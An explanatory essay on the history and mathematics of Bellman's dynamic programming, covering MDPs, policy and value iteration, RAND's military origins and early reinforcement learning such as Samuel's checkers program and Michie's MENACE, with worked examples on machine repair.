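# Bellman's Dynamic Programming, Reinforcement Learning and AIXI: Can a Theory of Ideal Agents Pay Off Decades Later?

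## What did Bellman work out about making decisions in sequence?

Dynamic programming is a mathematical method for making a series of decisions in which each choice changes the situation for the next. The American mathematician Richard Bellman developed it in the early 1950s for a decision-maker who knows exactly how the world responds to every choice. Decades later it became the framework of reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which machines learn how to act from the rewards they receive. In *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control* (1992), Sutton, Barto and Williams presented reinforcement learning as dynamic programming that uses experience instead of a model of the world. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter published a younger theory, AIXI, in 2000. It is a mathematical model of an ideal agent in an unknown world, and no computer can run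 it. Could it one day guide work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, as Bellman's theory came to guide work on reinforcement learning?

### States, policies and values

A small factory owns a machine that is either Good or Worn. Running a Good machine for one period earns 10 and leaves it Worn with probability 0.2; otherwise it stays Good. Running a Worn machine earns 4, and it stays Worn. The owner can instead repair a Worn machine, which costs 6 and stops production for one period, and the machine starts the next period Good. Should the owner repair a Worn machine or keep running it?

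Good and Worn are the *states* of this problem, and running and repairing are the *actions*. The figures 0.8 and 0.2 are *transition probabilities*, the chances of each next state given the present state and action. The earnings and the cost (10, 4 and −6) are *rewards*. A problem with these parts is a *Markov decision process*, or MDP, if the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter in the standard textbook of reinforcement learning by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto (2018), treats this condition as a requirement on the state rather than on the world, so the state has to include everything in the past that affects the future. *Markov Decision Problems*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Washington, gives an example from mechanics, where a body's position and momentum are enough to predict its path, however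 it came to be there. If a machine that had run for twenty periods wore out faster than a newly repaired one, "Good" would not be a complete enough description, and the owner would have to add the machine's age to the state.

A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each state. (It may also assign probabilities to several actions, but the machine example does not need that.) Much of Bellman's advance lies in this simple idea. Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, described the older way of solving such problems, which was to list every possible sequence of decisions, work out what each would bring, and pick the best. For fifty periods with two choices in each, that means 2⁵⁰ sequences, about a thousand trillion. The method is even less suitable when chance plays a part, because a sequence fixed in advance takes no account of how things turn out. Bellman pointed out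 that someone carrying out such a process only needs to know what to do now, given the current state, rather than the whole sequence. Since a Good machine always runs, this leaves two policies to compare for the machine: repair it whenever it is Worn, or never repair it.

One of Bellman's examples from that lecture shows how simple such a rule can be. The owner of two gold mines has a single digging machine. Each time the machine works in a mine, it either brings up a fixed fraction of the gold left there or breaks for good, and the chances differ between the mines. The best policy is to dig where the expected immediate yield of gold is largest relative to the risk of losing the machine. In the autobiography that his colleague Dreyfus excerpted in *Richard Bellman on the Birth of Dynamic Programming* (2002), Bellman recalled being intrigued because the answer was easier to express as an action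 than as a formula for the unknown function. But two of his colleagues, Samuel Karlin and Harold Shapiro, found more complicated problems of the same kind in which the rule fails, so a general method was still needed.

To compare policies, the owner needs a single number for a stream of future rewards. The usual choice is the *return*, the sum of the rewards with later ones counting for less. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 if it comes now, 9 if it comes next period and 8.1 the period after. Discounting also keeps the sum finite. A reward of 1 every period for ever has a return of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9.

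The *value* of a state under a policy is the expected return from starting in that state and following the policy from then on. The *value function* assigns each state its value. The *action value*, or Q-value, is the expected return from first taking a particular action in a state and then following the policy.

### The Bellman equation

The return has a property that makes everything else possible. Write r₁, r₂, r₃ for the rewards in successive periods. Then

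r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … = r₁ + γ(r₂ + γr₃ + …)

and the bracket on the right is simply the return as it will look one period later. Now take expected values on both sides. The left side becomes the value of the present state. On the right stand the expected immediate reward and γ times the expected value of the next state. The Markov condition justifies that last step, because what follows from the next state does not depend on how the machine got there. For a policy π, with R(s, a) for the expected reward of action a in state s and P(s′ | s, a) for the probability of moving to state s′, the result is

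Vπ(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) Vπ(s′)

where the sum runs over all possible next states. This is the *Bellman equation* for a fixed policy. There is one such equation for each state, and the unknowns are the values themselves. An infinite future has turned into a small piece of school algebra.

Suppose the owner never repairs. A Worn machine then earns 4 for ever:

V(Worn) = 4 + 0.9 V(Worn), so V(Worn) = 40.

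A Good machine earns 10 and moves on to one state or the other:

V(Good) = 10 + 0.9 [0.8 V(Good) + 0.2 V(Worn)], so V(Good) = 17.2/0.28, or about 61.4.

If the owner instead repairs every Worn machine, the equation for Good keeps its form and the one for Worn changes:

V(Worn) = −6 + 0.9 V(Good).

Solving the two equations gives values of about 75.6 for Good and 62.0 for Worn. Repairing adds 22 to the value of a Worn machine and 14 to the value of a Good one. Both policies have the same action for a Good machine, so the gain of 14 comes entirely from what happens once it wears out.

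The owner can compare two policies by trying both, but the number of policies multiplies with every state added, so trying them all is hopeless when there are many states. Bellman instead used what he called the *principle of optimality*. In an optimal policy, whatever the starting state and the first decision, the remaining decisions must form an optimal policy for the state the first decision leads to. If they didn't, the owner could replace them with better ones and raise the total, so the original policy would not have been optimal. Dreyfus records that when the mathematician Oliver Gross objected that the principle was not rigorous, Bellman replied, "Of course not. It's not even precise." Bellman thought a good principle should guide the intuition. The replacement argument is sound for a finite MDP, but infinite sets of states require technical conditions that others worked out later.

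The principle reduces the choice of a whole policy to a choice of one action. If the owner will act optimally from the next period on, only the present action remains to be settled, and the best one is whichever makes immediate reward plus discounted future value largest:

V∗(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V∗(s′) ]

This is the *Bellman optimality equation*, and V∗ is the optimal value function. The quantity in square brackets is the optimal action value. For a Worn machine, repairing has a value of 62.0 and running has a value of 4 + 0.9 × 62.0, or about 59.8. Delaying the repair by one period therefore lowers the value by about 2.2, while never repairing lowers it by 22.

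*Finite Markov Decision Processes* emphasizes that once the owner has the optimal values, no further planning is necessary. Looking only one step ahead usually leads to bad decisions, but it is optimal for the long run if the owner uses V∗ to evaluate the next states, because V∗ already includes all the later consequences. An owner who has the optimal action values doesn't need to look ahead at all, or to know the transition probabilities when choosing an action.

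### Policy iteration and value iteration

The optimality equation is difficult to solve because it contains a maximum. Without the maximum, the equations would be linear and any standard method could solve them. With it, the best actions determine which linear equations to solve, but finding those actions requires already having the solution. Two procedures resolve this circularity.

*Policy iteration* starts from any policy at all and alternates between judging it and improving it. Take the policy of never repairing.

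1. Evaluate the policy by solving its Bellman equation. The values are 61.4 for Good and 40 for Worn.
2. In each state, ask whether a different action now, followed by the old policy, would do better. For a Worn machine, repairing once gives −6 + 0.9 × 61.4, or about 49.3, which beats 40. So the new policy repairs Worn machines.
3. Evaluate the new policy. The values are 75.6 and 62.0.
4. Look again for improvements. Running a Worn machine now gives 59.8 against 62.0 for repairing, so nothing changes and the procedure stops.

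Step 2 tests whether one repair, followed by a return to the old habits, is an improvement, but it then switches to repairing every time. *Dynamic Programming*, the next chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, gives the theorem that justifies this. If deviating once is at least as good as not deviating, then deviating again at the next opportunity is also at least as good, and repeating the argument for every later occasion turns the single deviation into the new policy. Each round therefore either produces a strictly better policy or leaves the policy unchanged, and a policy that no such change can improve satisfies the optimality equation. The procedure must end because a finite MDP has only finitely many deterministic policies, and it often ends quickly. In one of the chapter's examples, the manager of a car-rental firm decides how many cars to move overnight between two branches, each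 with up to twenty cars, which gives 441 states. Starting from the policy of never moving any cars, the procedure reaches the optimum in four rounds of improvement.

*Value iteration* skips the full evaluation. It starts from arbitrary guesses at the values, puts them into the right-hand side of the optimality equation, and uses the results as the new guesses. *Value Iteration*, a section of the same chapter, derives the method from policy iteration by cutting each evaluation to a single pass through the states. If the first guesses are all zero, the values after N passes are the best expected returns for an owner who will close the factory in N periods.

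| Periods left | Good | Worn, if run now | Worn, if repaired now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 4.0 | −6.0 |
| 2 | 17.9 | 7.6 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 24.3 | 10.8 | 10.1 |
| 4 | 29.4 | 13.8 | 15.8 |
| 5 | 34.0 | 18.3 | 20.5 |
| No end | 75.6 | 59.8 | 62.0 |

With three periods or fewer to go, the owner should run a Worn machine to the end. With four or more, repairing it is better. The decision stops changing by the fourth pass, when the values are still less than half of what they will become. This is common, and it is useful because the owner needs the decision, not the exact values. Bellman made a similar point in 1954. He described one kind of successive approximation "in function space", which improves guesses at the values, and another "in policy space", which starts from a guessed policy. He preferred the second because the policies mattered most and the approximations could then never fall.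 His version differed slightly from the procedure above. It evaluated the first policy exactly, then repeatedly applied the update with the maximum.

Value iteration converges to the right values from any starting guesses because each update brings different sets of guesses closer together. Suppose two people start with guesses that differ by at most 20 in any state. Each computes the worth of an action as its reward plus 0.9 times an average of their guesses about the next state. The rewards are the same for both and the averages differ by at most 20, so the results differ by at most 18. Each person then takes the worth of the best action in each state as their new guess. These new guesses also differ by at most 18, because if the two people's figures for every action are within 18 of each other, so are their maxima. After the next update the guesses differ by at most 16.2, then about 14.6,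 and the gap shrinks towards zero. If one person starts from the true optimal values, the update leaves those values unchanged because they solve the equation, so the other person's guesses must converge to them. The equation can't have two different solutions, because the update would have to bring them closer together while leaving both unchanged.

Mathematicians call an update with this shrinking property a *contraction*. Lecture notes from MIT (2009) prove the property from two conditions named after the statistician David Blackwell. Raising the guesses must never lower the results, and adding a constant to every guess must add no more than a fixed fraction of that constant to every result. The discount factor is that fraction. For the machine, the gap between a first guess of zero and the true values is 75.6, and 63 passes bring it below 0.1. With a discount factor of 0.99, the gap would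 shrink about ten times more slowly. *Dynamic Programming Lecture #15*, from the University of California, Santa Barbara, reaches the same conclusion by limiting how much later rewards can matter. If no single reward exceeds G in size, everything after the first N periods can add at most Gγᴺ/(1 − γ) to the return. With rewards no larger than 10 and γ = 0.9, rewards after the fiftieth period add about 0.5 at most, so a planner can ignore them with little error.

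Discounting is more a convenience than a necessity, and Bellman (1957) did without it in *A Markovian Decision Process*. The total return then grows forever, but Bellman proved that under certain conditions it grows at a steady rate, which is the same from every starting state and is the best long-run average any fixed policy can reach. The main condition is that the states form one connected system rather than several separate ones. The owner who repairs the machine earns a long-run average of about 7.3 per period, while the owner who never does earns 4. When returns are discounted, the best choice can depend on the discount factor. Below about 0.71, the owner cares so little about the future that running the Worn machine becomes the better choice.

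### What the method takes for granted

All of this assumes that the owner has the right numbers. If the 0.8 were 0.4, so that a Good machine usually wore out after one period, the owner would do better not to repair a Worn machine. It would be worth 40 if left alone and only about 33.5 if the owner kept repairing it. The two choices are equally good when the probability is about 0.51. An owner who believes it is 0.8 when it is really 0.4 will solve the Bellman equation correctly but follow the wrong policy. The calculation can't correct this error because it takes the transition probabilities as given and doesn't use experience. Learning the probabilities, or learning to do without them, is a separate problem.

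The designer must also specify the rewards at the start. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* warns that they must express only what the designer wants achieved. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may find a way to capture them and still lose the game. On a large enough computer, dynamic programming would always find that way.

The owner must also be able to tell which state the machine is in. A harder version of the repair problem in Bellman's 1957 paper shows how to get around this in some cases. The machine there has several sources of failure, some of them hidden, and its chances of breaking down or producing defective items depend on age. Bellman therefore defined the state by what the owner does know, which is how many items the machine has produced since each source was last examined. The owner chooses whether to carry on, inspect or replace parts, aiming for the lowest expected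 cost per item. This works because the failure probabilities depend only on those counts. The equation can't be applied when no such set of known quantities captures what matters to the decision.

In passages that Dreyfus reprints, Bellman remarked that the control theory of the day assumed that cause and effect were understood, the objective was known, and state variables could be measured as accurately as desired. "In the real world," he added, "none of these assumptions are uniformly valid."

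Even when they all hold, the problem can be too large to compute. Bellman's machine with hidden faults has one state variable for each source of failure, which is a count. If each count can take 100 values, one source gives 100 states, two give 10,000, three give a million and five give ten billion. Value iteration must store a number for each state and revise it on every pass. Bellman named this problem the *curse of dimensionality* in the preface to his 1957 book. In *Functional Approximations and Dynamic Programming*, Bellman and Dreyfus (1959) described the limits for computers of their time. The method was extremely efficient with one state variable and feasible with two, but three variables with 100 values each required more fast memory than any machine they could use had.

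Faster computers have raised this limit but not removed it. Backgammon meets every other condition, since the rules are known, the whole board is visible and winning is a clear reward, but it has about 10²⁰ states. In 2018, *Finite Markov Decision Processes* estimated that the fastest computers would take thousands of years to solve backgammon's Bellman equation exactly.

Bellman and Dreyfus already had a partial remedy, which was to represent the value function as a weighted sum of standard polynomials and store only the weights instead of a table. The computer could then calculate the value of any state when needed. For five variables, this replaced ten billion entries with 252 weights, or 3,003 for a finer fit. The method took more computing time, and its values were approximate. Bellman and Dreyfus tested it on a control problem with one variable, where they could check it against the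 ordinary table, and the printed values differed by less than 0.02. They had devised the method for problems with four and five variables, but for those they gave only the number of weights and no worked example.

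## Was dynamic programming idealized theory or applied operations research?

Bellman developed dynamic programming on military problems, for a client that wanted answers. The Bellman equation can still look like pure theory in a textbook, because it assumes a decision-maker who knows every probability, sees the state and has a fixed objective, and few people with real decisions to make are in that position. But its applied origins make it a weaker precedent for AIXI than a theory that had lain idle for decades until computer scientists found a use for it.

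### Bombers and gold mines

The client was the US Air Force, the main funder of the RAND Corporation, a research institute. In the summer of 1949, Bellman was a tenured associate professor at Stanford with a growing interest in number theory, and was consulting at RAND. In the autobiography that Dreyfus excerpted, Bellman recalled asking a colleague, Ed Paxson, what RAND was interested in. Paxson suggested multistage decision processes, and Bellman started work on them.

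The problem of the two gold mines and the fragile digging machine came out of this work. Bellman wrote that its equation "arose in multi-strike analysis", a phrase the economist Judy Klein (2007) explains in *Cold War, Dynamic Programming, and the Science of Economizing*. In 1951 RAND was comparing types of bomber and plans for repeated nuclear attacks. The digging machine stood for an aircraft carrying an atomic bomb, the mines for two targets, and the gold for the damage done. A real digging machine that broke down halfway through a shift would still have brought up some gold, but Bellman's brings up nothing, because RAND's study gave a bomber no credit if the defenders shot it down short of the target. Bellman could publish the mining version because it contained no secrets.

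A planner who knew the probabilities could apply this solution without a computer. Suppose that one mine holds 100 units of gold and the other 60, and that a successful dig brings up half of what is there. The machine survives a dig in the richer mine with probability 0.8 and in the poorer one with probability 0.9. The expected yield is 40 units in the richer mine and 27 in the poorer one. Dividing each by the chance of losing the machine gives 200 and 270, so the owner should start with the poorer mine. Calculating the yield of the first two digs confirms this. Digging in the poorer mine and then the richer one yields 27 + 0.9 × 40 = 63 units on average, while the reverse order yields 40 + 0.8 × 27 = 61.6.

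The probabilities were the hard part, because aircraft had dropped only two nuclear bombs in war and nobody could estimate the chance of success from past missions. According to Klein, RAND's staff worked out expected damage and losses from the type of aircraft, the bomb, the weather and the enemy's geography. By 1950 they had calculated expected outcomes for more than 400,000 bomber configurations. The probabilities that Bellman's equation treats as known were therefore estimates, which RAND produced at great expense and nobody could test.

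Klein also argues that the Air Force, as the client, influenced the form of the answer. It had more use for a rule about which target to attack next than for a figure for the total damage an ideal campaign would do. Bellman's preference for working with policies suited that need, although he remembered that a mathematical surprise had drawn him to it.

The mathematics soon went beyond anything the Air Force could use. Bellman and Sherman Lehman studied a continuous version of the gold-mining model, in which the owner could divide the machine between the mines and change the fractions at any moment. A commander cannot divide a bomber between targets in this way. By then Bellman was studying the model for its own sake, and the continuous version interested him because it connected his method with the calculus of variations, the classical theory of finding the best curve or function.

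In the early 1950s Bellman had to choose between Stanford and a full-time post at RAND. He described the choice as one between being a "traditional intellectual" and a "modern intellectual" who used his results on the problems of contemporary society. Choosing RAND took some courage because, as Dreyfus notes, mathematicians of the time looked down on applied work. Bellman also gave as a reason that he had found he could not do the number theory he wanted to do. MacTutor's *Richard Ernest Bellman*, a biography in an online archive of the history of mathematics, dates the move to 1952, while INFORMS's *Richard Bellman at RAND*, from the professional society for operations research, gives 1953. RAND's publications list includes more than 300 documents that Bellman wrote between 1948 and 1967.

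Even then, Bellman did not set out to compute anything. He had learned to regard numerical solution as "the last resort of an incompetent mathematician". Two things changed his mind, and he came to believe that "theories stand or fall, ultimately, upon numbers." First, when he and his colleagues attacked control problems with the calculus of variations, a small change in a problem could change the whole solution, so each problem needed its own ingenious treatment. Second, digital computers were arriving, including RAND's own machine in 1953. Bellman recalled that inventing algorithms had not been very interesting when there was nothing to run them on.

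Bellman developed dynamic programming for decisions involving chance. It took him several years to notice that it also applied to control problems without chance, which became one of its main uses. An example is bringing a disturbed system back to rest as quickly as possible. "I should have, but I didn't," he wrote. He added that such connections look obvious only with hindsight, which is a reason to be cautious about using this history to predict what another theory will do.

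### The story of the name

Bellman's famous account of how dynamic programming got its name can't be right as he told it. He wrote that in the autumn of 1950 he needed a name for his work on multistage decisions, and that the Secretary of Defense, Wilson, had "a pathological fear and hatred of the word, research". Bellman wanted to hide from Wilson that he was doing mathematics. His interest was in planning, but he thought "planning" was a bad word, so he chose "programming". He added "dynamic" because he believed nobody could use it as an insult.

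Charles Wilson cannot have been the reason for the name "dynamic programming", which was in print before he became Secretary of Defense in January 1953. John von Neumann had sent Bellman's first public paper on the method, *On the Theory of Dynamic Programming*, to the National Academy of Sciences in June 1952. Bellman published his autobiography in 1984 and may have misremembered which official he had been worried about.

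The worry itself is plausible. Klein notes that many Americans associated government planning with fascism and communism, and that RAND's consultants sometimes used other words for it. But the word "programming" also has a more ordinary explanation. The armed forces already called a plan of action a program, and George Dantzig, whose method of linear programming Bellman had encountered at RAND in 1948, used the word in that sense. An Air Force officer would have understood "programming" to mean planning, regardless of Wilson.

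The anecdote is better evidence of how Bellman saw his work. He remembered "really doing mathematics" inside an organization that the military paid to solve military problems.

### Others with the same idea

Several other people had already reached the same method by working on practical problems. Klein's *Rules of Action for War and Recursive Optimization* (2007) begins with Pierre Massé, a French hydroelectric engineer. When war broke out in 1939, France was short of coal, and each month the managers of the electricity network had to decide how much water to release from their reservoirs. Releasing water saved coal immediately but used up water that could have saved coal later. If managers kept the reservoirs full, water would go to waste in the three years out of four when the autumn was wet, but if they emptied them, they would run short in the fourth.

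Massé's rule was to release more water as long as an extra unit was worth more in the turbines now than it was expected to be worth if left in the reservoir. To calculate the expected value of stored water, Massé started at a future date and worked back to the present month by month. This method, which Massé published in 1944, is essentially dynamic programming. The RAND researchers had not seen it by 1950.

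In the United States the idea came from work on inspecting munitions. During the Second World War the statistician Abraham Wald developed *sequential analysis*, in which an inspector decides after each test whether to accept the batch, reject it or test another item, instead of fixing the number of tests beforehand. At RAND in 1948, Kenneth Arrow, David Blackwell and Meyer Girshick rewrote Wald's problem as a recursion in which the best decision at each stage depends on the expected losses at the next.

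Two years later Arrow, Jacob Marschak and Theodore Harris applied similar reasoning to stocks of supplies for the US Navy, which by 1953 had to track more than three million different items. Businesses already used a simple rule: when stock fell to some level *s*, they ordered enough to bring it back up to *S*. An American general had described what amounts to the same rule in 1939, with 3,000 aircraft for operations and 2,000 in reserve to cover the delay before factories could replace losses. Arrow, Harris and Marschak showed how to choose *S* and *s* when demand is uncertain, given the costs of ordering, storage and running out.

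Bellman acknowledged his debt to Wald and to Arrow's group in the 1952 paper. Arrow and his colleagues had taken an ordering rule from business practice and tuned it. Bellman, Irving Glicksberg and Oliver Gross later used Bellman's equation to ask which kind of rule is best. Lloyd Shapley's *Stochastic Games* (1953) extended the same reasoning to two opponents whose joint choices determine both the payoff and the probability of each possible next state. If one player has no choices, Shapley's game is an MDP. Bellman cited Shapley's paper in the printed version of a 1953 lecture, when discussing games in which each player tries to ruin the other.

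In a 1957 address, which Klein reproduces in part, Arrow said that Massé and Wald had recognized the principle and that his own group had applied it to inventories, but that Bellman was the first to see how general it was. That seems right, and it means Bellman's own contribution was theoretical. Engineers and statisticians had solved particular cases because they needed the answers, and Bellman saw that problems about reservoirs, munitions and spare parts had the same mathematical form.

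### How much of it reached practice?

Bellman already claimed a wide range of applications in the 1953 lecture. He listed production lines, patient scheduling at a clinic, university investments, factory machinery replacement and department store purchasing policies. He called these "problems of the future as well as of the immediate present".

Ronald Howard did much to make such problems solvable. According to Stanford MS&E's *Engineering good decisions*, a memorial by former students and colleagues, Howard invented policy iteration as a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He published it in a 1960 book. Unlike Bellman's earlier method, policy iteration evaluates every new policy exactly. Bellman judged it the most important method of its kind. Of Howard's two mentors, Philip Morse liked elegant mathematics, while George Kimball, who worked with Howard on projects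 for the consulting firm Arthur D. Little, wanted solutions to practical problems.

Mail-order catalogues were an early commercial application. Simester, Sun and Tsitsiklis (2006), in *Dynamic Catalog Mailing Policies*, cite Howard for the idea, current by 1960, that a firm should choose who receives a catalogue based on long-run profit. Suppose a catalogue costs $1 to send, and a customer who has not bought for a while has a 2% chance of placing an order that earns the firm $30. The expected return is 60 cents, so a firm that considers only this catalogue will not send it. If receiving the catalogue also raises the expected profit from the customer's later orders by 70 cents, the firm gains 30 cents by sending it. In MDP terms, the customer's history is the state, and mailing a catalogue changes the probability of each possible next state.

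Forty-six years later, Simester and colleagues reported that catalogue firms invariably ignored this and mailed the customers who seemed most likely to order from the current catalogue. The reasons were mostly a lack of suitable data and had little to do with the Bellman equation. To learn how a catalogue affects a certain kind of customer, a firm must have sent it to some of them and not to others. The company that supplied the data had mailed 59% of its customers in an average period, but 93% of some of the most valuable groups and as few as 9% of some of the least valuable, so for some groups it had little to compare. Many retailers did not even keep complete records of whom they had mailed. A 1998 model was projected to raise profit by about 16%, but it became very hard to compute with more than two state variables. Even so, the German firm Rhenania had used a long series of mailing tests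 to build a policy of this kind and had done well from it. Simester and colleagues' own policy also did well enough in a large field test to support their model, though it left room for improvement.

D. J. White surveyed the whole field for MDP studies whose results had been implemented or had at least influenced a decision. After the survey's first few years, *Real Applications of Markov Decision Processes* (1985) reported few studies whose results had been implemented, although researchers were modelling more and more problems as MDPs. The sequel, *Further Real Applications of Markov Decision Processes* (1988), also included analyses that merely used real data. *A Survey of Applications of Markov Decision Processes* (White, 1993) classified a collection of papers by their use of real data, their results about the structure of the solution and their special computational methods.

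Surveys of this kind probably miss some successes, because a firm has little reason to publish a method that saves it money. Even so, 25 years after Howard's book, researchers had built many more models than managers had used. The inventors of dynamic programming had practical problems in mind from the beginning, but the method had still not come into general use.

Klein describes how Robert Lucas and Edward Prescott, in a 1971 paper, began to use Bellman's recursion to explain how firms and markets behave, whereas earlier economists had used it to advise planners. In 1960 the economist Dale Jorgenson had seen no evidence that a model of this kind would help explain a real economy. The theory therefore produced a large benefit that specialists had not expected, about twenty years after it was developed. But people had already used the method to solve practical planning problems before Lucas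 and Prescott adopted it.

### Bellman on learning

Bellman did some work on learning himself. In the summer of 1951, while he was working on the gold-mining equation, he also studied one "which arose in learning processes" with Harris and Harold Shapiro. They never published their long paper about it, but their colleague Samuel Karlin published some results. The bibliography that Bellman printed with his 1953 lecture includes work by the psychologists William Estes and Robert Bush and the statistician Frederick Mosteller, who modelled how the probability of a response changes from trial to trial. Models like these describe how an animal or a person learns, but don't show a decision-maker how to learn well.

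Bellman took up that second question in a 1956 paper on the design of experiments, and more fully with Robert Kalaba in *Dynamic Programming and Adaptive Processes* (1959). Bellman and Kalaba wanted a mathematical foundation for control under ignorance, including "machines that 'learn.'" They noted that a decision-maker may not know the effects of its decisions, how long the process will last or even its overall purpose. They concentrated on the case where the probabilities are fixed but unknown.

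They solved this by treating knowledge as part of the state. The decision-maker starts with a *prior*, a distribution that gives a weight to each possible value of the unknown probability, and revises it by Bayes' rule after each observation. The state then consists of the physical situation and the current distribution, and an action changes both. Because this state includes everything the decision-maker has learned, the principle of optimality applies as before.

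The factory owner can use this method when the chance that a Good machine stays Good is unknown. Suppose every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely at first. After *m* periods in which a Good machine stayed Good and *n* in which it wore out, the probability that it will stay Good next time is (*m* + 1)/(*m* + *n* + 2). The two counts contain everything the owner has learned, so "Good, 8, 2" is a complete description of the state. The equation for a Good machine becomes

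V(Good, m, n) = 10 + 0.9 [ p V(Good, m + 1, n) + (1 − p) V(Worn, m, n + 1) ]

where p is the fraction above. With eight successes and two failures it is 0.75.

The uncertainty can change the decision. Suppose the owner has just bought a Worn machine and has no observations yet, so the estimate is 0.5. If that were the true probability, repairing the machine whenever it wore out would be worth about 39.3 and never repairing it would be worth 40, so the owner should leave it alone. But the true probability could be anything, and repair gains more when it is high than it loses when it is low. Averaged over all the possibilities, always repairing is worth about 42.7. An owner who gives up on repairs after a run of quick failures can do better still. Repairing is also the only way to learn more about how long a Good machine lasts, because a Worn machine left running gives no information about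 that. This is the problem of *exploration*, in which an agent may have to take an action partly for what it will learn, and Bellman and Kalaba's equation handles it exactly.

Bellman and Kalaba conceded that the general problem effectively could not be solved numerically, because the value depends on a whole probability distribution. In special cases they could reduce the distribution to a few numbers, as with the two counts. Their example had one physical variable and a random disturbance of unknown probability. With the two counts, that made three state variables, already too many for a finely divided table on the computers of the time. A second unknown probability would have added two more counts. They wrote down the equations for their example but did not compute a solution.

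Bellman continued this work in a 1961 book, *Adaptive Control Processes*. Klein reproduces one of its illustrations, of a pursuer chasing a rabbit. A mathematician of the older school calculates the whole curve of pursuit in advance, while Bellman's pursuer looks up at intervals and heads for wherever the rabbit is. The two methods are equivalent if the rabbit runs at a known, constant speed, but if its course is uncertain, the pursuer who keeps looking is more likely to catch it.

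Unlike later reinforcement learning, these works offered no way to learn with little computation. Bellman and Kalaba's decision-maker needs a prior over the ways the world could work, and before it acts, it has to plan for everything it might observe. AIXI has the same two requirements on a far larger scale. Most reinforcement learning methods no longer aim to learn in the best possible way, and instead use rules that improve an estimate after each experience. Bellman had the right equation for an agent that learns, but no procedure that such an agent could carry out except in very small problems.

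Dynamic programming therefore applied idealized assumptions to practical problems from the start. The problems came from bombing plans and military stores, and Bellman had an exact, usable solution to one of them within two years of Paxson's suggestion. It took decades to extend the method to agents that learn by trial and error without a model. Other researchers were already building such agents in the 1950s, but few of them used Bellman's equation.

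## How far did reinforcement learning get without Bellman?

The idea that an agent can learn from rewards came from psychology. In 1911 Edward Thorndike proposed the *law of effect*: an animal becomes more likely to repeat a response that brought satisfaction in a given situation, and less likely to repeat one that brought discomfort. Psychologists call the strengthening of a response "reinforcement". *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning* (Barto and Dietterich, 2004) traces the term "reinforcement learning" to the first attempts to build this process into machines.

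In a 1948 report quoted in *Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2019), Alan Turing outlined a machine that would learn from pleasure and pain signals. When the machine had no instruction for a situation, it would choose at random and record the choice provisionally. A pain signal would cancel all the provisional entries, and a pleasure signal would make them permanent. Turing did little to develop the idea. In 1954 Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark used a digital computer to simulate a neural network that learned from reward, and Marvin Minsky described an analogue network of the same kind in his Princeton doctoral thesis.

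The law of effect is a poor guide when the reward comes long after the action that earned it. A checkers player makes dozens of moves before winning or losing, and the result alone doesn't show which moves mattered. Minsky named this the *credit assignment problem* in 1961. Bellman's equation addresses it by giving every state a value, so the player can judge a move by the state it leads to. Builders of learning machines reached much the same answer by experiment.

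### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel studied machine learning in his spare time while working at IBM. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) estimated that exploring every path through a game would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices. His program therefore looked only a few moves ahead and rated the resulting positions with a *scoring polynomial*, a weighted sum of features such as piece advantage, freedom to move and control of the centre.

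The program picked a move by working backward from the positions it had scored. Suppose it has two moves. The opponent's possible replies to the first lead to scores of 8 or −3, and the replies to the second lead to 4 or 2. A sensible opponent chooses the reply with the lower score, so the first move is worth −3 and the second 2. The program plays the second move, and 2 becomes the *backed-up score* of the current position.

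Samuel used these backed-up scores to improve the polynomial. At each turn, the program compared the score it had given its previous position with the backed-up score of the present one. If the first was 5 and the second 9, the earlier estimate had probably been too low. The program then gave more weight to features that had counted in favour of the earlier position and less to those that had counted against it. Samuel wanted each position's score to resemble the score at the end of the most likely line of play. Correcting an estimate using a later one, instead of waiting for the final result, is called *bootstrapping*. It allowed the program to learn after every move without anyone telling it which moves were right.

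Samuel also tried a simpler method, storing positions with their backed-up scores. The program had stored about 53,000 of them by 1959. If a search three moves deep reached a stored position whose score came from another search three moves deep, the program was in effect looking six moves ahead. This version played openings well and handled most endings, but Samuel estimated that it would need at least twenty times as many positions to improve its middle game much.

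An early problem with this method led Samuel to something very like Bellman's discount factor. With two kings against one, nearly every move left the program in a winning position. Those moves all had the same score, so the program couldn't pick out the ones that brought the win closer. Samuel solved this by shrinking each score slightly every time the program backed it up by a move, so that a quick win scored higher than a slow one. Several of his earlier attempts at learning had failed because they lacked this "sense of direction".

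A more basic weakness appears in one of Samuel's footnotes. If the only aim is for each score to match later ones, a polynomial that counts the squares on the board succeeds perfectly, because that number never changes. Samuel prevented this by including the piece advantage and keeping its weight fixed. In the Bellman equation, the rewards rule out such solutions because the values have to account for the rewards the agent receives.

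After eight or ten hours of machine time, the program learned to play better than Samuel did. In a first series of 28 games against a copy of itself that did not learn during play, it went from extremely poor play to what Samuel called "a better-than-average player". But its weights fluctuated wildly. At least twenty different features had the largest weight at some point, and two of them dropped out and came back with the opposite sign. Samuel traced some of the instability to specific causes, such as new features becoming dominant on too little evidence, and made several fixes. In the next 28 games the learning version won 18, lost 4 and drew 6, compared with 16 wins and 12 losses before. The comparison is rough because a programming error had stopped the copy from being updated for part of the second series. Samuel thought the procedure now looked stable, but warned that so few games could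 not prove this or show that the program would find the best weights.

### Matchboxes and a balancing pole

Donald Michie in Edinburgh built a learning machine without a computer. *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (Michie, 1963) describes MENACE, a set of 287 matchboxes that played noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). Each box stood for one position that the opening player could face, with rotations and reflections counted as the same. It held beads in different colours, one for each move. The operator shook the box for the current position, tilted it and made the move that matched the first bead to reach the front.

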